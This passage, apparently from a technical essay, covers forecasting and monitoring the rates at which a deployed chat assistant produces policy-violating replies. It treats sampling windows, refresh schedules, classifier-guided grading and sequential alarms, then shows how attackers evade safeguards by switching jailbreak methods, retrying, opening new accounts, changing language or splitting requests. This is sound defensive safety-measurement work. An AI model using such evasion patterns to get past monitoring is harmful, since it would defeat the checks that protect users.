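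The replay caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect replay, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The actual worst was 21×, for calculator hacking. If older conversations contributed a factor of at most 2.5 to that error, the replay must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software behind the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

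The 2.5× figure is the study's most direct evidence of how quickly conversations become outdated, because the model, replay and grader stay the same. Over roughly ten weeks, no category's rate changed by more than about that factor because of the change in conversations. But the figure comes from only one pair of releases, and it reflects more than changes in what users wanted, because earlier replies in the older conversations came from GPT-5.2 and users might have responded differently to GPT-5.4. For calculator hacking, the evidence is also weak because the replay produced so few cases to compare.

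A much larger gap in time and setting makes the estimates less accurate. Replays of WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave a mean error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations.

### Weekly variation under one model

Weekly data suggest that failure rates also change between model releases, so an estimate may go out of date while the model is still in use. Williams and colleagues measured the rate of each failure week by week under GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, dropping weeks with less than half the usual amount of data. They left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment.

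For the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than they changed between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger. The largest changes came with new models, as with calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. A developer who updates estimates only at each release will catch most of the large changes but miss a good deal of the ordinary variation within each deployment.

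OpenAI was also updating the system prompt, so changing traffic may explain only part of this variation. Whatever the cause, an old estimate is now out of date.

Chance may also account for some of the variation. GPT-5's window lasted almost 14 weeks. If the weekly figures come from the roughly 200,000 conversations listed for that model, an average week had about 14,500. A failure with a true rate of 20 per 100,000 would then appear about three times a week, and weekly counts from one to five would not be unusual. The weekly plots have error bars for this uncertainty, but it is harder to correct for when comparing medians.

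Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long windows, hoping for broader coverage and less sensitivity to the season. After seeing the weekly data, they concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. They reasoned that if rates move this much under one model, conversations from just before a release should resemble those just after it more closely than conversations from months earlier.

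This holds only if the change in the rate lasts. If a rate drifts upwards over two months, the last two weeks are the best guide to the next two. If it fluctuates around a fixed level, recent weeks are no better a guide than old ones, and a short window only adds noise. The team did not rerun the forecasts with shorter windows to check this, and presents the conclusion as what the results suggest "taken at face value".

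### Traffic and failures that the study could not cover

All four releases were chat models in the same series, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about step changes in what a model can do. A new tool can lead people to make requests that appear in no old conversation, so replaying old conversations won't produce them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI described always-on agents called dots, built on GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary chats seem a poor guide to how people will use these agents.

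The sample also leaves out a lot of current use. Besides the business accounts, API use and conversations with file attachments mentioned in the first section, it excludes Codex and everyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models. An error of 1.5× in the remaining chats is weak evidence about the error in a company's automated use of the same model.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team used a second language model to simulate tool results. This simulator had access to the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A third model tried to pick out the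 real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. That is good evidence that the replay is realistic, but it doesn't test whether a forecast for one agent holds up after the next one's release.

None of the accuracy figures apply to failures below the method's floor of about one in 200,000 messages.

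### Running the same check on a published estimate

Anyone can make this comparison if the developer publishes a forecast and later a measured rate. It takes a few divisions.

In the GPT-5.4 system card, for example, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. The measured rate was 63.4, so the multiplicative error was 63.4 / 46.6, or 1.4×. The persistence forecast, which reuses GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0, was closer, with an error of 63.4 / 56.0, or 1.1×.

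The card's forecast was also too low. OpenAI expected the rate in the live product to be below 46.6, because the forecast left out filters and other safeguards outside the model, but the actual rate was higher. The comparison is not exact, since the team revised the replay between the card and the paper. The revised forecast was 36.5, which made the error for harassment larger.

The reader should then check whether chance could explain the gap. With a failures in one sample and b in the other, chance alone keeps the multiplicative error below about

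exp(1.645 × √(1/a + 1/b))

in nine comparisons out of ten. OpenAI drew a similar 90% range in the GPT-5.6 card. If both samples contain the same number of failures, the limits are roughly as follows:

| Failures in each sample | Error that chance could produce |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8× |
| 10 | 2.1× |
| 30 | 1.5× |
| 100 | 1.3× |
| 1,000 | 1.1× |

For harassment, the measured rate corresponds to about 444 failures in 700,000 replies. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it corresponds to about 93 failures. With these counts, chance could plausibly account for an error of up to 1.2×, so it probably doesn't explain the forecast's error of 1.4×, but it could explain the old rate's error of 1.1×.

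The formula does not work when one sample has no failures, and such a sample does not show that the true rate is zero. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a failure with a true rate of 3 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. Finding none in a sample of that size is therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 3 per 100,000.

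These checks don't work if the measurement method changed between the two figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment violations in about 56 of every 100,000 turns. Less than three months later, the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. Most of this apparent improvement must come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment, because when it simulated both models with the same pipeline, it found significant changes only in sexual content and mental health. OpenAI says the pipeline had changed so much that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened.

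When no comparable outcome exists, a reader can still look for the replay error, which a developer can measure without waiting for a new release. For the GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and got a median error of 1.2×, with larger errors mainly in rare categories. The forecast for the new model also depends on how much conversations change after the sampling window closes, which the replay error doesn't measure.

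## Choosing the sampling window and the refresh schedule

Whoever produces a traffic-weighted rate has to decide how many weeks of traffic to use and when to replace the result. A longer sampling window contains more failures, which reduces random error, but its older weeks may no longer resemble current use. The best length depends on how fast the rate is changing, how rare the failure is and how many responses the developer can grade.

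### The best window when the rate drifts steadily

Suppose a developer grades n responses a week and averages the last m weeks. If the true rate moves by at most d a week, the estimate can lag behind the current rate by up to about d × m/2, because the average response in the window is m/2 weeks old. The window contains n × m responses, so for a rare failure with true rate p the random error is about √(p/(n × m)). Together:

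error ≈ d × m/2 + √(p/(n × m))

The lag grows with m and the random error shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the window with the smallest total error:

m = (p/(n × d²))^(1/3)

The table applies this to a failure rate of 10 per 100,000 and 50,000 graded responses a week. Drift and errors are per 100,000.

| Drift per week | Best window | Failures in the window | Lag | Random error | Total error |
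|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.6 weeks | 63 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.7 weeks | 14 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 weeks | 5 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 7.0 |

In practice the developer should round the window to whole weeks, because weekday and weekend traffic differ. The exact length matters little. With a drift of 1, any window from two to four weeks has a total error within 5% of the minimum, but a twelve-week window has nearly double the minimum error. Minimising the squared error instead makes the best window about a quarter longer.

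When drift is fast, even the best window gives a nearly useless estimate, such as a rate of 10 with an error of 7. Grading more responses helps, but the smallest possible error is 1.5 × (p × d/n)^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many responses.

About half of the ChatGPT failure rates in the last section changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in roughly ten weeks. A rate that climbs steadily from 10 to 15 in that time drifts by 0.5 a week, which makes the best window just over four weeks. Part of the change in the ChatGPT rates came from a new model, so 0.5 is only a rough guide.

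The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long to keep an estimate. Each week after the window closes can add another d to the error, whatever the window's length. After about 1.5 × m weeks, this added error can be as large as the estimate's initial error. This is about 19 weeks at a drift of 0.1, four weeks at a drift of 1 and ten days at a drift of 5.

### Why the same cube root appears in learning theory

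Learning theorists have studied the closely related problem of how much old data to use when training a model on a changing source. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, trace the work back to Helmbold and Long, who kept the inputs fixed and let the correct answers drift. Bartlett then let both drift together, with a limit Δ on how far the distribution could move between consecutive examples. Long later showed that a learner can keep its error to the order of (νΔ)^(1/3), where ν measures how flexible the family of models is, and Barve and Long proved that this bound is tight.

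The learner reaches that error by training on only the most recent examples, and the best number of them is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3). The window formula above is a special case. The theory counts single examples instead of weeks, so the drift per response is d/n. Substituting d/n for Δ and the failure rate p for ν gives n × m responses, which is the same window.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina also measured drift differently, as the largest change in expected loss for any model in the family. Earlier work used the L₁ distance between distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. That distance is hard to estimate from a finite sample and can be large when nothing relevant to the learner has changed. With a single safety rate to estimate, the new measure is the change in that rate, so d should come from measured failures rather than from how far the request mix has moved.

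### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The formula requires d, which is usually unknown and takes a long time to measure. At 50,000 responses a week and a rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical week has five failures, and chance alone moves the weekly rate by about 4.5 per 100,000. If the rate were drifting by 1 per 100,000 each week, the best window would be under three weeks, but a developer would need about twelve weeks of data to be fairly confident of that drift.

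*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an algorithm that chooses the window without estimating the drift. It starts with the newest observation and repeatedly doubles the window, each time comparing the current window's estimate with the estimate from a window twice as long. If the two differ by no more than random error could explain, the longer window is safe to use. If they differ by more, the distribution has changed, and the algorithm stops at the shorter window. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the drift in advance.

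A simplified version works on weekly counts. Suppose a developer grades 50,000 responses a week and finds nine failures in the newest week and seven in the week before. The difference of two is well within what chance would produce, so the developer pools the two weeks, for a total of 16 failures. The two weeks before that had six failures in total. The difference is now ten, which is more than two standard errors (one standard error is √(16 + 6), or about 4.7), so the developer stops at two weeks and reports 16 failures per 100,000 responses. Pooling all four weeks would have given 11 per 100,000.

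This shortcut lacks the published guarantee, but the published tolerance is too loose to use for rare failures. With a standard error bound for yes-or-no outcomes (Hoeffding's inequality), a 5% chance of error and 50,000 responses, the algorithm would accept differences of more than 6,000 per 100,000. A failure rate of 10 per 100,000 could rise a hundredfold without stopping the algorithm. The tolerance has to depend on the number of failures seen, as it does in the shortcut.

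Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, made that kind of change for shares that sum to one, such as a request mix. The error bounds come from the data, and the list of possible categories can change and need not be known in advance, which suits traffic in which new kinds of request keep appearing.

### What a small sample cannot detect

Short windows also make it harder to rule out failures that nobody has seen before. In the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour above some rate. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each. A failure needs an expected count of about 20 for the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times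 to be that low.

The detection threshold is therefore about 20 divided by the number of responses:

| Responses audited | Lowest rate the audit reliably detects, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40 |
| 200,000 | 10 |
| 700,000 | 2.9 |
| 2,000,000 | 1 |

A developer who replaces one audit of 700,000 responses with fourteen weekly audits of 50,000 gets fresher results, but each weekly audit could miss a new failure fourteen times as common as the rarest one the single audit would reliably catch. At the rates measured for GPT-5.4, a weekly audit would have reliably found only two categories of disallowed content, harassment and sexual content.

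Developers can fix this by keeping the old batches and auditing them together with the new one. A new failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 would then reach 20 expected cases after four weeks, and one that occurs 2.9 times per 100,000 would get there after fourteen weeks. Pooling can't shorten that wait, but if each frequent refresh discarded the old batches, the expected count might never reach 20. A developer may also sensibly use two windows on the same data, a short one for estimating common failures and a long one for finding rare ones.

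Estimating a failure rate takes more observed failures than detecting that the failure occurs. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules, and says this takes roughly 100 confirmed violations for a relative error of no more than 20%. At a failure rate of 10 per 100,000, finding 100 failures would take about a million graded responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also suggests about a million samples, but for an event with a probability of one in 100,000, which would produce only about ten cases.

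### Separate schedules for weights and failure rates

Updating the weights takes much less work than updating the group failure rates because it requires no grading. In the three-group example from the first section, harmful-intent requests are 0.1% of traffic, so 100,000 sorted requests contain about 100 of them. By Liu's rule, that is enough to estimate their share to within about 20%. Estimating the overall failure rate of 9 per 100,000 with the same precision takes about 1.1 million graded responses, and grading a response takes more work than sorting a request.

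The failure rates differ among themselves just as much. To collect 100 failures, the developer needs:

- 2,000 responses to harmful-intent requests, which fail 5% of the time
- 50,000 responses to sensitive requests
- 5 million responses to everyday requests

A developer could refresh each group's failure rate on its own schedule, for example the harmful-intent rate every week and the everyday rate a few times a year. The harmful-intent rate takes the least work to measure, contributes more than half of the total, and is the one that attackers are trying to raise. Finding 2,000 harmful-intent requests means sorting about two million requests, but only the responses to those 2,000 need grading.

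This saving depends on the developer sampling each group separately. A uniform sample of 100,000 responses would include only about 100 from the harmful-intent group, and about five of those would be failures.

### Using a classifier to choose what to grade

Scoring each response for risk with a classifier allows finer choices about which ones to grade than dividing responses into groups. The developer samples high-scoring responses more often and gives each one proportionally less weight, a method called importance sampling. If a response was 50 times as likely to be sampled as it would have been at random, it counts for one-fiftieth as much. Because the weights correct for the uneven sampling, the classifier's errors don't bias the result as long as every response has some chance of selection.

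Liu shows that the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the chance of failure. In the three-group example, the failure rates are 2, 200 and 5,000 per 100,000, so the sampling rates should be in the ratio 1:10:50. If the developer sampled the groups at those relative rates, grading 100,000 responses would find about 240 failures, compared with nine in a uniform sample. The random error in the overall rate would fall from about 3.0 per 100,000 to 1.6, as if the developer had graded about 3.5 times as many responses.

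Finding 27 times as many failures therefore reduces the grading needed by much less than a factor of 27. Nearly all the extra failures come from the harmful-intent group, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about the everyday group, where the sample still contains only about two failures. Grading would fall further only if the classifier could find the risky requests in everyday traffic.

Pinterest has used this approach every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company measures the share of views that go to policy-violating content. It samples items according to their views multiplied by a risk score, and a language model labels the sample. Compared with sampling by views alone, the risk score raised the proportion of violating items in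 the sample by 6.0×, 11.4× and 10.8× in three policy areas. As in the three-group example, those increases overstate the saving in labels. Dobi and colleagues warn that very uneven scores reduce the effective sample size.

Replacing human reviewers with a language model cut the cost per label by about 95% and the wait from days or weeks to under 24 hours. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

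The developer of an AI assistant shouldn't expect similar sensitivity for a rare failure. If 10 in 100,000 responses fail, detecting a 5% change between two weeks with uniform sampling would take about 6,300 failures in each week, which means grading 63 million responses per week. Adding labels also stops helping at some point. Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, daily changes came less from sampling error than from shifts in topics and from unclear or inconsistent labelling decisions.

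Attackers are a particular problem for this method because they look for requests that the classifier scores as harmless. The resulting failures rarely enter the sample, and when one does, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps. Liu recommends recalibrating the scores on recent data and drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample at random, regardless of score. If the random part is 20%, no response can count for more than five times its normal weight.

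Williams and colleagues, who used uniform samples, suggest that future versions of their method oversample risky conversations to reach rarer failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query. This could reduce the compute needed to measure group failure rates, but it does not measure how many people send the query.

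### Refreshing on a calendar or after an alarm

The simplest policy is to refresh on fixed dates. The cost is predictable, and the estimate still picks up slow changes that would never look alarming in any one week. But if the failure rate doubles the day after a refresh, the change goes unnoticed until the next one.

An alarm can shorten that wait, but testing the data again and again with an ordinary significance test produces false alarms. With a 5% test each week on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that stays valid however often someone checks it. It has four steps:

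1. Use the original sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on the old failure rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest increase that isn't worth acting on.
3. As new graded responses arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began. This bound has to be valid at all times at once, which makes it wider than an ordinary one.
4. Raise the alarm if the lower bound exceeds the old upper bound plus the tolerance.

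If the true rate never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the developer chooses. The test also ignores harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, and only shifting the digits raised the alarm consistently, although it was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

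A simpler test on failure counts shows the trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose the old rate is 10 failures per 100,000 responses, and the developer grades 50,000 responses a week and wants to detect a doubling. At the old rate, a week has five failures on average. The developer keeps a running score that starts at 1 and, after each week, multiplies it by 2^X × e^(−5), where X is the number of failures that week. An alarm is raised if the score reaches 20. While the rate stays at 10 per 100,000, the score's expected value stays at 1, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues.

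If the rate doubles, a typical week has ten failures and multiplies the score by 6.9, so the alarm comes after about two weeks. Cutting the false-alarm chance to 1% requires a score of 100, which takes about three weeks. Smaller increases take much longer to detect. If the rate rises by only 50%, this test needs about 15 weeks, and even a test designed for that increase needs about six. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows a similar pattern for a more general method, with larger increases having shorter expected delays. Rarer failures also take longer to detect. If the old rate is 1 per 100,000, detecting a doubling takes about 15 weeks.

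A long quiet period makes the alarm slower. Each ordinary week multiplies the score by about 0.2, so after four such weeks a doubling would take five weeks to detect instead of two. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas has the same weakness, because months of good results hold down the average. They describe a standard solution, which is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. A false alarm is then certain eventually, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ steps, or 100 weeks with weekly steps and δ at 1%.

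These guarantees can fail if the starting rate is poorly measured or the responses aren't independent. The 2.7-week window in the first table contains about 14 failures, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 16 per 100,000 on its failure rate. A cautious alarm has to use 16 as its baseline, so it would have little power to detect a rise from 10 to 20. The tests also assume independent responses, so if one person sends the same jailbreak 30 times, they count the results as 30 separate pieces of evidence. Sampling at most one response per user in each period largely avoids this.

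An alarm also needs a constant supply of graded responses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for human grades by adding many labels from a model and using a few true labels to correct the model's bias. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. True labels alone raised the alarm at about step 530. Adding 15 model labels to each true one brought that forward to about step 500, or about 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller. The guarantee against false alarms stayed the same, but even the best alarm came about 170 steps late. Wrong answers to hard questions are also far more common than the failures in a safety estimate.

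Alarms therefore work best as an addition to scheduled refreshes, which detect slow drift and keep the baseline well measured. Alarms can then detect large increases between refreshes.

### Launches and major events

Developers know in advance when they will release a model, add a tool, launch in a new country or change a filter, so they can start grading replies that day instead of waiting for an alarm. An alarm goes off only after enough failures have accumulated to be statistically convincing. If an assistant sends 100 million replies a week and its failure rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, 20,000 extra failures occur during a two-week delay.

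The window formula also assumes that the rate drifts, but a launch may make it jump. An average across the jump describes neither period. The developer should start a new window at the launch and grade more responses for the first few days to make up for its short length. At the pace of the GPT-5.4 study, about 50,000 conversations a day, one day is enough to detect a new failure with a rate of 40 per 100,000, and a week is enough to detect one with a rate of 5.7 per 100,000.

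Elections, wars, public health emergencies and the publication of a working jailbreak also warrant a refresh, even when the product hasn't changed. Some of the resulting changes fade and others last, so it is worth refreshing again about a month later.

### A schedule by speed of drift and severity of harm

The table below assumes a failure rate near 10 per 100,000 and 50,000 graded responses a week. For less severe harms, such as rude replies, the refresh intervals are based on when an estimate's age doubles its error. For severe harms, such as help with suicide or weapons, the intervals are shorter, based on a judgement about how much harm finding out late could cause. A developer who doesn't know the drift should start with the moderate row.

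| Drift in the failure rate | Sampling window | Renew the weights | Renew failure rates: less severe harm | Renew failure rates: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: about 0.1 per 100,000 a week | 12 or 13 weeks | Monthly | Every four months | Monthly, with an alarm in between |
| Moderate: about 1 a week | 2 to 4 weeks | Weekly | Monthly | Weekly, with an alarm in between |
| Fast: 5 or more a week | 1 week | Daily | Weekly | Daily, with people reviewing every failure that a classifier flags |
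| Sudden: a launch, a filter change, a major event or a new jailbreak | Starts at the change | Immediately | Within a week, and again after a month | On the first day, then daily until the rate settles |

Daily and weekly refreshes for severe harms are affordable only if the developer concentrates grading on the risky groups and pools older batches when looking for new failures. Severe failures too rare to appear in these samples still require tests with hard prompts.

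## Why attackers who respond to defences break the weighted average

Much ordinary drift in usage happens regardless of the developer's defences. Tax questions, for example, peak in mid-April whether or not the developer changes a filter. A developer can keep up with this kind of drift by sampling recent traffic. Attack traffic, however, depends partly on the defence. When a safeguard blocks a jailbreak, the people who used it have a reason to look for something else, so installing the safeguard shifts traffic away from the sample the developer tested it on.

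Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for tracking drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier. In problems such as spam filtering, the changes do depend on the classifier. Spammers learned to fool the early filters, then switched to new tricks once the filters could detect the old ones.

### What old logs leave out

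Let d stand for the defence, meaning the model, system prompt and filters together. For attackers, both terms in the weighted sum depend on it:

R(d) = Σₖ w(k,d) × r(k,d)

The group failure rate depends on the defence in two ways. A stronger filter blocks more of the same requests, and it also changes which requests people send. To keep these apart, write r(k; d, e) for the failure rate when defence d handles requests that people wrote while facing defence e. If a developer replaces defence 0 with defence 1, the estimates are:

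| Estimate | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Re-weighting the old failure rates | Σ w(k,1) × r(k; 0, 0) |
| Replaying old traffic (deployment simulation) | Σ w(k,0) × r(k; 1, 0) |
| The true new rate | Σ w(k,1) × r(k; 1, 1) |

Neither method covers the requests that people write in response to the new defence. Combining the two methods gives Σ w(k,1) × r(k; 1, 0), which still leaves those requests out.

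### An example with two attack methods

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, all using method A, and 20 of them succeed. The developer builds a safeguard against method A and replays the old traffic. Successful attacks fall from 20 to 2, a 90% reduction.

After the launch, 40 of the 100 attacks switch to method B, which works 30% of the time. The 60 that still use method A produce 1.2 successes and the 40 that use method B produce 12. The total of 13.2 is 6.6 times the forecast, so the safeguard has cut successes by about a third instead of 90%.

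| Attacks that switch to method B | Successes | Compared with the forecast of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1× |
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.4× |
| 40 | 13.2 | 6.6× |
| 64 | about 20 | 10× |
| 100 | 30 | 15× |

If 64 attacks switch, the safeguard has achieved almost nothing, and if more do, there are more successes than before.

A better analysis of the old logs would not have fixed the forecast. A second population of attackers might also have sent 100 method A attacks under the old defence, but with 40 of the attackers giving up when the safeguard arrives. The remaining 60 attacks produce 1.2 successes. Both populations leave identical logs and get the same forecast, yet the first has eleven times as many successes. To tell which population it faces, the developer needs other evidence, such as what happened after earlier changes of defence, or results from testers who try to get round the new one. If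 a few people had already used method B, a replay would include their attacks and could show that the method works 30% of the time, but not how many others will adopt it.

Re-weighting also misses the switch if both methods belong to the same request group. Grading responses to new traffic gives the right answer, but only after the attackers have switched. On the first day, the developer may well measure a rate close to the forecast and conclude that the replay worked.

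The numbers are invented, but people who test defences know the pattern. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences which looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers could optimise against them.

### Retries, returns and moves elsewhere

Attackers can also distort the count by trying again, without finding a new method. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) studied refusals by 15 models in two public collections of conversations, using cases where a model refused one prompt but answered a nearly identical one. Of the non-empty messages that users sent straight after a refusal, 58% retried or rephrased the request and another 20% escalated to jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 6.5% after an answer. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers, so the percentages may not apply to a current consumer product.

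To see what retries do to a forecast, suppose that 100 attackers each keep trying until they succeed or have made 20 attempts, and that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. At 20% per attempt, they send about 494 requests and 99 of them succeed. A safeguard then cuts the chance to 2%. Two-thirds of the attackers now use up all 20 attempts, the group sends about 1,660 requests, and 33 attackers succeed. Replaying the original 494 requests would have forecast about ten successes. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3.4, entirely because the attackers' share of traffic has more than tripled. (Real attempts aren't independent. A prompt that has failed ten times will probably fail again, although an attacker may also learn from each refusal.)

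A ban may stop an attacker only temporarily. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other AI models. Someone who returns under a new account looks like a new user in the data, so a developer who counts banned accounts may count one person several times.

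If the attacker moves to another service, the developer's rate improves even if the harm still happens. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an influence operation against the Japanese prime minister. The same person also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning it. A traffic-weighted rate rightly counts the refusal as a safe response, but it doesn't measure whether the refusal prevented any harm.

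Requests can also move between one developer's own models. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Because these safeguards also hinder legitimate users, OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and its coding agent easily retry a prompt on a less capable model. A failure rate for Sol alone would omit the results of those retries, so the developer also needs a rate for the whole service.

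When attackers move to another language, the grader can miss failures. In the two-method example, suppose the 40 attacks that switched are also in a language in which the grader catches only half the failures. The measured total would be 7.2, while the true total would be 13.2.

Splitting a request into parts causes a similar problem. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same title as the one by Dalvi and colleagues, notes that criminals who learn that one huge fraudulent transaction attracts attention may make many small ones instead. A grader that judges an assistant's replies one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of the parts, while the number of apparently harmless requests goes up. OpenAI also runs automated checks across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would make clear.

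### Attempts, accounts, people and harms

How much a safeguard appears to help depends on what the developer counts. Suppose the developer bans an account after five failed attempts, and each of the same 100 persistent attackers responds by opening a new one, up to four accounts each in all.

| Unit | Succeeded before | Succeeded after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 20% | 2% | 90% |
| Account (up to 5 attempts) | 67% | 9.6% | 86% |
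| Person (up to 20 attempts) | 99% | 33% | 66% |

All three rows describe the same events. Replay measures the top row because it grades individual replies. The bottom row shows how many people obtained harmful help, and it is the hardest to measure because the developer sees accounts and has to guess which ones belong to the same person.

A rate per conversation falls between the rate per attempt and the rate per account, depending on how attackers divide their attempts among conversations. It equals the rate per attempt if they start a new conversation for every attempt, and the rate per account if they keep to one conversation per account. If attackers change this habit, the published figure could move even though the defence works as well as before.

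The choice of unit also affects how certain a result looks. In Kireyev's data for GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals appeared to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. The 95% interval ran from 6.0 to 10.3 when Kireyev treated conversations as independent, but from −5.9 to 22.2 after allowing for repeat users.

A safeguard can look better or worse when harms are counted instead of people. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. If an attacker needs three separate answers and can make up to 20 attempts at each, a safeguard can cut the chance of getting all three from 97% to under 4%, a larger improvement than the rate per attempt suggests. But an attacker can also use one success on many victims. OpenAI found a scam network in Cambodia that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It also found that some AI-generated social media posts drew tens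 of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. In cases like these, the number of failed responses is a poor guide to harm.

### Games between a classifier and its opponents

Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between Classifier and Adversary. Adversary can alter malicious items but not innocent ones, and every alteration reduces what Adversary gains. Adversary looks for the changes that get an item past Classifier with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of success. A spammer, for instance, won't edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

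This rule explains why a safeguard can make a previously rare method more common. Suppose a success is worth V to an attacker, and method B takes extra effort C per attempt compared with method A, measured in the same units as V. Under the old defence, method B raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, so switching is worthwhile only if C is less than 0.10V. Under the new defence, it raises the chance from 2% to 30%, so switching is worthwhile if C is less than 0.28V. The 40 attacks that moved to method B came from attackers for whom C was between 0.10V and 0.28V. These attackers were already in the old traffic, but nothing they sent showed how much effort they would accept.

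Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that attackers don't have perfect knowledge of a classifier, and studied how an attacker could learn enough to defeat one. An attacker learns something about an assistant's defence from every refusal or answer, which is another reason to expect retries.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which Jury publishes a classifier and Contestant can then change his input, at a cost, before it is classified. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected will change his input only if that costs less than 2. In the paper's example, a school admits children according to the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents learn of the rule and buy more books. Jury's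 best choice is the classifier that is most accurate after Contestant has responded. For a safety estimate, the equivalent is to judge a proposed defence by r(k; 1, 1), which replay can't measure. The paper gives efficient algorithms that come close to the best classifier for some kinds of cost, but proves that even approximating it is NP-hard in general.

Doing well on recorded inputs can conflict with doing well against people who respond. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses a measure called Stackelberg regret, which compares a learner with the best fixed classifier and accounts for the different responses that classifier would have provoked. The usual measure, external regret, holds the recorded inputs fixed. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, proved that in the worst case a learner can do nearly as well as possible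 on one measure and badly on the other. A developer who picks whichever safeguard does best on replayed inputs is relying on external regret.

### When repeated re-estimation settles down

These games require some knowledge of what attackers want and what resources their methods take, which a developer seldom has. The theory of performative prediction doesn't need this knowledge, because it describes only how the data as a whole respond to a model (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, *Performative Prediction*, 2020). In its notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this approach assumes people's response is smooth instead of modelling their motives.

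A stable point is a model that is the best choice for the data it brings about:

θ* = the θ that minimises the expected loss on data from D(θ*)

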